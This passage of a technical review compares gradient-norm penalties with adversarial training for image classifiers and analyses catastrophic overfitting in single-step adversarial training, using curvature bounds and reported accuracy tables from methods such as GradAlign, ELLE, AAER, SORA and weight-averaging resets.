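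| Training | Clean error | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Estimated bound, 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% | 100% | 2.06 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% | 100% | 5.22 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% | 55.30% | 5.15 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% | 100% | 10.82 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% | 58.32% | 12.10 |

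Training with the stronger penalty took less than half as long as adversarial training at 8/255. Its error rate was about seven percentage points lower on clean images but almost 13 points higher under attack at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman describe the advantage of adversarial training as slight, at about five points, but that figure fits only the network adversarially trained at 2/255. That network also had a lower error rate than the penalised one on clean images and at the smaller attack budget, so the penalty's only advantage over it in this experiment was shorter training time.

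The estimated bound failed for the penalised network. The bound on its error at 8/255 was 55.30%, but attacks raised the error to 58.69%. The inequality behind the bound is a theorem, so the estimate of ω must have been too small. Finlay and Oberman estimated ω by sampling perturbations around batches of images and extrapolating from the largest values with a statistical model of extremes, which can miss rare peaks. The bound also failed, by a smaller margin, for the network trained at 2/255, where the bound was 16.02% and the error under attack at that budget was 16.80%.

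Gaussian smoothing offered a sounder check because its certificate does not use gradients, so masked gradients cannot raise it. With this method, the network trained with the squared ℓ2 penalty had a certified accuracy of 53% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, compared with 60% for networks that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images and 74% for those of Salman and colleagues, who added adversarial training. The penalty had evidently produced some real robustness, but less than training on perturbed images did.

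On ImageNet, the penalised network took 34 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for an ordinary one. Finlay and Oberman did not compare it with an adversarially trained network, because training one would have taken too long.

### A stronger result on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, made that comparison on a Swin Transformer, a more recent kind of image classifier with smooth activations. They minimised

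0.8ℓ(x) + 1.2ε‖g‖₁, with ε = 4/255,

using double backpropagation and only unperturbed images. Dividing by 0.8 turns this into the first-order estimate for a budget of 6/255, so the penalty allows for an attacker half as strong again as the one in the test. Both methods started from the same kind of pretrained network. The accuracies under AutoAttack were:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
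|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial (3 steps of PGD) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gradient penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the compute per batch. It fell short by 0.4 points at ε = 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255, so the gap roughly tripled or quadrupled each time ε doubled. The penalty omits a term that grows with ε², which would produce a pattern like this, although accuracy is only an indirect measure of the loss. The adversarial network was trained only for ε = 4/255 and might have done better at the smaller values if trained for them.

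Gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a network look more robust than it is, is unlikely to explain these figures. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and doubling the number of steps in the other attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. The penalised network's accuracy was 54% on perturbations computed on the network itself and 64% on perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network. If the penalised network's gradients had been misleading, the perturbations from the other network would probably have lowered its accuracy more.

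### Why the activation function matters

Earlier gradient penalties had done poorly on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected ReLU. They took a pretrained ResNet-50, swapped its activations, fine-tuned it briefly and then trained copies by both methods:

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
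| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points when training with the gradient penalty and by one point with adversarial training. The ReLU network trained with the penalty could barely classify clean images, so the main problem was in the training. A small change in the weights can switch a ReLU on or off and make the input gradient jump. Double backpropagation differentiates the gradient norm as if every unit stayed in its current state, so the update it computes ignores the jump.

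Finlay and Oberman had nevertheless trained ReLU networks with a penalty. Their finite step may have helped by crossing some of the kinks, but they also used a different dataset and penalty, so the two experiments don't show whether it did. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also report that training failed even on smooth networks without an adaptive optimiser and a small initial learning rate.

Smooth activations did not remove the remainder. On clean ImageNet images, the penalised and adversarially trained Swin networks had the same average ℓ2 gradient norm, 0.31, and nearly the same normalised curvature, 2.15 and 2.17. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradient and curvature grew faster in the penalised network between a clean image and its attacked version. Over random perturbations within the budget, the penalised network's mean squared deviation from linearity was more than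 twice that of the adversarially trained network. These differences away from clean images probably account for much of the gap in robustness.

An experiment that applied the penalty at perturbed images supports this explanation. One epoch of this training, starting from the adversarially trained network, gave 56.5% robust accuracy at 4/255. That is almost five points higher than with the penalty on clean images, but only 0.4 points higher than with adversarial training alone. A gradient penalty therefore adds little once training covers the inputs around each image.

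### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

The case for the penalty is weaker on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.7% on clean images for the penalty, compared with 42.1% and 69.8% for adversarial training. However, their adversarial baseline is weak. A similar network that You and Lee trained with ten-step PGD reached 48.3% under AutoAttack and 81.5% on clean images, which is better than the penalty on both.

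Faster attacks have also reduced the penalty's computational advantage. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes through the network per batch for the penalty and eight for three-step PGD. By the same count, single-step adversarial training takes four. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 42.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 79.8% on clean inputs for a single-step method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The N-FGSM network of You and Lee did slightly better on both measures with a smaller architecture.

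Training with the penalty is more stable. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the Swin network with single-step attacks, its robustness collapsed after about 43 of 100 epochs. Just before the collapse, the network was 0.8 points less robust than the penalised network, whose robustness never collapsed.

Any strong gradient penalty seems to reduce clean accuracy somewhat. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) proves a version of this for kernel ridge regression, a simpler method that predicts from similarities between inputs. For that method, strengthening the penalty always reduces the model's effective degrees of freedom and worsens its fit to the training data. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, and it isn't a reason to prefer adversarial training, which reduced clean accuracy slightly more than the penalty did on ImageNet.

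*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) proposes replacing the search for perturbations with a penalty on changes in the prediction. Each gradient computation then needs one forward and one backward pass. The paper notes that its expansion describes only the linear region close to the input, while a multi-step attack can cross into others. A kink creates the same weakness in the gradient penalty.

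Training on perturbed images is still the better choice for the highest robustness, and the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench uses it. The two ImageNet networks with more than 60% robust accuracy needed only three PGD steps, so a gradient penalty would have saved about three of every eight passes. In the 2024 figures, robust accuracy with the penalty is lower than with perturbed images by a point or less for perturbations of 1/255, but by four or five points for perturbations of 4/255.

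## Whether the linear estimate survives single-step training

A gradient penalty saves time by dropping the search for perturbations. Single-step adversarial training, as in FGSM, keeps the search but uses only one gradient for it. The network then trains on the perturbation that would be worst if the loss were linear in the input. Training also changes the loss, and can make the linear estimate wrong.

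### How much a single step can miss

Let δ₁ be the perturbation of size ε that maximises ⟨g, δ⟩. The loss at x + δ₁ is no lower than the lower end of the two-sided bound, and the worst-case loss is no higher than the upper end. The two ends are βε² apart, so

M(ε) − ℓ(x + δ₁) ≤ βε².

A single-step attack that starts at x and uses the full budget ε therefore reaches a loss within βε² of the worst case. For network A from the earlier comparison, with β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.1. For network B, with β = 200 and the same budget, this bound is 2, but the shortfall cannot exceed 1.35 because B's worst-case loss is at most 1.35 and cross-entropy loss cannot be negative.

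The shortfall can approach twice the largest remainder because the loss may curve downward in the attack's direction and upward in another. Suppose the input has two coordinates, s and t, the ℓ2 budget is ε, and the loss changes by as − βs²/2 + βt²/2, with a small and positive. The gradient at the start points along s, so the attack moves along s and raises the loss by aε − βε²/2. Moving along t would raise it by βε²/2. The shortfall is therefore βε² − aε, which approaches βε² as a shrinks. If the loss is convex, the shortfall is at most βε²/2.

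For training, the useful form of the inequality is

M(ε) ≤ ℓ(x + δ₁) + βε².

Single-step training lowers the first term on the right. It can do this by lowering the loss across the whole ball or by bending the loss so that the single step lands in a dip. The training loss falls in both cases, but the bending raises β and can leave the worst-case loss as high as before.

In the extreme case the attack lowers the loss. Since it gains at least ε‖g‖∗ − βε²/2, a negative gain requires

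β > 2‖g‖∗/ε.

At a budget of 8/255, a single step can lower the loss only if β is more than 64 times the gradient norm. At a budget of 0.1, network A would need a β above 40, which it does not have, so a single step always raises its loss. Network B would need a β above only 10, so the step may lower its loss.

Most networks in the experiments below use ReLU and have no finite β, but a similar statement holds for them. The loss initially increases along the attack's path. If the loss is lower at the end than at the start, its slope must become negative somewhere along the path, and there the gradient differs from the original gradient g by more than ‖g‖∗ in the dual norm.

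### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with one attack step per image and a budget of 8/255. They tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten starting points:

| Attack used in training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.3% | 44.0% |
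| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Single-step training took about 12 minutes and seven-step training took 69. The two networks that scored zero had been fairly robust earlier in training, then suddenly lost their robustness, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping just before the collapse left the network in the first row with 38.9% robust accuracy, but only 71.1% clean accuracy.

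They suggested that the network overfits to a narrow set of perturbations. When FGSM starts from the clean image, it changes every colour value by exactly ε up or down, so it only reaches the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, while a random start also produces points inside the ball.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by moving each perturbation that PGD found to a corner before training on it. The network reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so training only on corners doesn't reduce robust accuracy if the attack finds the right ones.

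Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. Clipping holds each coordinate to within ε of its original value, and for a step of size α the average squared ℓ2 length after clipping is

d(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

For the 10/255 step, this corresponds to a change of about 7/255 per coordinate instead of 8/255. The bound on the remainder depends on the squared ℓ2 length, so it falls by about 21% on average. For the 16/255 step, every coordinate ends up at the edge of the ball, so the perturbation has its full length and the bound does not fall, which fits the collapse in the table.

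If length is what matters, a shorter step without randomness should work equally well. With early stopping, FGSM from the clean image reached 45.4% robust accuracy with a step of 7/255, compared with 45.6% with a random start and 36.4% with the full step. A random start also extended the range of budgets that single-step training could handle only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

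### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the exact worst case if the gradient is constant throughout the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close the gradient is to constant with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point in the ball, averaged over images. Gradient alignment equals 1 for a linear loss and is close to 0 when the two gradients are nearly perpendicular.

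In one ResNet-18 trained with FGSM at 8/255, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM for about the first 22 epochs. Then, within one epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

The cosine gives a lower bound on how much the gradient changes. A vector at an angle θ of at most 90° to g differs from g by at least ‖g‖₂ sin θ. This is 31% of the gradient's length for a cosine of 0.95 and 99.9% for a cosine of 0.05. After the collapse, a random move within the budget typically changes the gradient by about its own length, so a linear prediction based on g is of very little use.

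The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, trained at 10/255. One filter had become a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. A little noise in the image switched on many of that filter's ReLUs, which changed the gradient. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify individual filters that caused the collapse.

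Single-step training works at first because random initial weights give well-aligned gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that alignment starts at 0.5 or higher for one-layer convolutional networks with many filters and image patches, and they measured 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a multiple of one minus the alignment to the training loss. The penalty doesn't depend on the length of the gradient, so only training on the FGSM examples reduces the slope. GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but differentiating the gradients made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone.

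*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports experiments on a simple architecture in which high local linearity seemed sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but not necessary. This is consistent with the inequality for the shortfall, which limits how far a single step can fall below the peak loss when β is small. When the loss is strongly curved, a step may still happen to land near the peak.

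### A linearity penalty without second derivatives

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, found a way to penalise curvature using only values of the loss. Their method, ELLE, picks two random points u and v in the ball and a random point w = (1 − s)u + sv on the line between them. If the loss were linear, its value at w would be the same mixture of its values at u and v. ELLE penalises the squared difference,

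(ℓ(w) − (1 − s)ℓ(u) − sℓ(v))².

For a loss with smoothness constant β, the quantity in brackets is at most βs(1 − s)‖u − v‖²/2 in size. Since s(1 − s) is at most 1/4 and u and v are at most 2ε apart, this is at most βε²/2, the usual bound on the remainder. The reverse doesn't hold, because the loss may curve sharply in a direction that the samples rarely follow.

The penalty takes three extra forward runs and no gradient of a gradient. Training took less than half as long as with earlier linearity penalties. A variant, ELLE-A, applies the full penalty only after the measured difference jumps to more than two standard deviations above its past average, and then lets the penalty fade. The accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 were:

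| Training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 44.7% | 17.5% |
| ELLE | 42.8% | 18.3% |
| ELLE-A | 44.3% | 18.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 47.0% | 24.8% |

The best of the three single-step methods trails PGD training by 2.3 points at 8/255 and by 6.5 at 16/255. We would expect the gap to widen, because for a fixed β, doubling the budget quadruples how much of the loss a single step can miss. Linearity penalties evidently prevent the collapse, but they don't make single-step training as good as ten-step training when the budget is large.

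ELLE also improves other single-step methods. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues added it to N-FGSM, accuracy under AutoAttack at 12/255 rose from 21.2% to 26.4%.

### Adversarial examples that lower the loss

During a collapse, some training perturbations lower the loss instead of raising it. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, call an example abnormal if the loss after the attack step is lower than at the random point where the step began. This is the extreme case derived above, with the random point in place of x and the step size α in place of ε. Ignoring clipping, β must therefore be greater than 2‖g‖∗/α near every abnormal example, or, for a ReLU network, the gradient must have changed by more than its own norm.

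Lin and colleagues counted these examples while training with random starts at a budget of 16/255. A few were present from early on. Their number rose 19-fold in the ninth epoch, when the collapse began, and by the tenth it was about 66 times its earlier level. During the ninth epoch, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 weight updates.

They describe a feedback loop in which training on an abnormal example lowers the loss at a point where it is already too low, which distorts the loss surface further and produces more abnormal examples. To test this, they left the abnormal examples out of training, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. So training on these examples speeds up the distortion, but something else must also drive it. Normal examples can contribute too, since an attack that raises the loss a little may still miss a much higher peak.

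The AAER method penalises the number of abnormal examples, the size of their drop in loss, and how much further the logits move on abnormal examples than on normal ones. It needs no extra attack or backward pass. The penalty takes effect only once the attack begins to fail, whereas GradAlign and ELLE penalise curvature from the start.

### Choosing the step size from the curvature

An attack that overshoots the peak of the loss needs a shorter step, and the gradients at the start and end of the step, g and g′, are enough to estimate how much shorter. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) takes both from computations that single-step training already performs. It gets g′ by extending the backward pass for the weight update by one layer, to the input.

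Their warning signal, PertAlign, is the cosine between g and g′. For a small step of size α in direction v, the second-order approximation is g′ = g + αHv. Only the part of Hv perpendicular to g, written (Hv)⊥, turns the gradient, by an angle of about α‖(Hv)⊥‖₂/‖g‖₂. The cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so

1 − PertAlign ≈ α²‖(Hv)⊥‖₂² / (2‖g‖₂²).

In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Gradient alignment dropped at the same time, while ELLE's measure and the share of abnormal examples changed later.

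PertAlign has a blind spot. If the slope flattens without changing direction, g and g′ still point the same way and the cosine stays at 1. The step-size rule avoids this by using the slope along the attack. With p = sign(g), that slope is ‖g‖₁ at the start and ⟨p, g′⟩ at the end. Let q be the final slope divided by the initial one. On a quadratic, the slope changes at a constant rate, so it reaches zero, and the loss peaks, at a step size of

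α* = α/(1 − q).

If q, the ratio of the final slope to the initial slope, is 1/2, the peak is at twice the step just taken. If q is −1, the peak was halfway along the step, and the loss ended at its starting value. If q is below −1, the example is abnormal. If q is 1 or more, the slope isn't falling, and the attack should take the longest step allowed. The formula has the same form as ‖g‖∗/β, the distance at which the guaranteed gain from a linear attack is largest, but it replaces β with the measured rate at which the slope falls.

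SORA, the training method, uses a modified version of this rule. It replaces α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02, caps the result at 2ε, and averages q over past batches to set the step for the next batch. It then draws a separate step between zero and α* for each colour value. None of this requires another pass through the network.

Teymourian and colleagues vary the step because a collapsed network can overfit to one perturbation size. After training at 8/255, such a network resisted FGSM perturbations of 6/255 but failed against perturbations of 2/255 in the same direction. The corner experiment with PGD is consistent with this, because a multi-step attack can find the vulnerable sizes by itself.

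The method made the most difference on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset. These are the results at 8/255, with attacked accuracy measured by AutoAttack and ImageNet-100 standing for a 100-class version of ImageNet:

| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, attacked | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
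| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

Teymourian and colleagues ran each competing method with its published settings. They also searched for better settings, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss of accuracy on other datasets.

On PathMNIST, SORA kept adjusting its step size throughout training. Removing the adaptive step size cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draws lowered it by only 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the longest step in all but a few early batches, so the curvature estimate contributed little to its success there. With these settings, the rule shortens the step only when q falls below about 0.68.

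### Collapse as a drift of the weights

All these methods look at the loss as a function of the input. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, instead studies how the weights move during training. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved two sets of weights every 100 batches, the current weights and a running average that gives recent batches more influence.

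Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack and the ten-step attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44–46% and a cosine of 0.75–0.83 throughout.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the attack at each point. For pairs of weights saved after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69–77%, while the training loss changed by no more than 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that the training loss is almost flat along this direction, so random noise in the updates can move the weights out of the robust region and there is no gradient to bring them back.

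The flat training loss is weaker evidence than it looks. Training used label smoothing of 0.4, which for ten classes sets the target probability of the correct class at 0.64. If the reported loss includes this smoothing, it cannot fall below about 1.44, while uniform guessing gives 2.30. Even a large improvement against the training attack would then reduce the loss by only a modest percentage.

Delay could also explain the robustness of the average, more simply than random noise does. Each batch moves the average only 0.05% of the way towards the current weights, so a hundred batches after a sudden collapse, weights from after the collapse make up less than 5% of it. That delay alone could keep the average robust through the collapse, whether or not the drift is random. But it cannot explain every run, because in 7 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from an existing benchmark, the average never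 collapsed before training ended.

### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan's remedy replaces the current weights with their average when robustness starts to fall. After each epoch, the method measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images and resets the weights if accuracy is more than eight points below the best so far. The drop never exceeded 6.5 points in healthy runs, and it was at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of collapsing runs. On one run, raising the threshold from eight points to ten delayed the reset by one epoch and reduced the final accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.6% to 7.9%.

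The reset works on top of a single-step method that penalises differences between the logits for clean and perturbed images, much as the quadratic bound in the logits does. Pan compares it with published benchmark results at 8/255. The table shows average accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
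| LIET, the best earlier single-step method on the last two datasets | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| AAER | 47.4% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| ELLE | 32.5% | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

Single-step training now matches multi-step training at this budget and takes roughly half the time. ELLE on CIFAR-10 and AAER on Tiny-ImageNet have low averages, with standard deviations of 25 and 12 points respectively, which suggests that some runs collapsed despite the penalties.

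The resets account for only part of Pan's result. They never triggered on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it, but the reset triggered in only one run. The other run that had collapsed did not collapse again, even though the reset never triggered, so chance played a role. The best evidence for the reset is a control on the run where it triggered, in which resetting the weights at a fixed epoch, with no detector, gave 50.0%.

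Plain FGSM training reached only 38.3% even with resets. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift that eventually shifts the average too.

### One event seen from two sides

The two accounts are compatible as descriptions. The weights determine the loss at every input, so the loss can bend during training only if the weights change. The bound also restricts the kind of change Pan describes. If the loss under the single-step attack stays level while the worst-case loss climbs well above it, the inequality M(ε) ≤ ℓ(x + δ₁) + βε² can hold only if β is large. At 8/255, a gap of 1 between the two losses requires a β of at least 1,000. Weights that drift in a way that destroys robustness without raising the training loss must therefore drift towards high curvature or, in a ReLU network, towards gradients that change a great deal within the ball.

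The timing also agrees, because the gradients changed direction before robust accuracy dropped. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the single-step and multi-step directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before the drop. PertAlign gave a shorter warning in a different run. Qin and colleagues had found the same link between weak training attacks and a large γ in finished networks.

The two accounts differ mainly on what moves the weights. In the curvature account, single-step training rewards bending the loss, because a dip at the attacked point lowers the training loss. In Pan's account, noise and a flat direction are enough, without any reward. For plain FGSM, the evidence favours a reward. Accuracy under the training attack doubled during the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded. Lin and colleagues delayed the collapse by leaving out abnormal examples, and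 Pan attributes the failed rescue to a drift with a consistent direction. Random drift is more plausible for Pan's stronger method, which penalises logit differences. The penalty removes much of the benefit of bending the loss, yet the method still collapsed in half of its unguarded runs on CIFAR-10.
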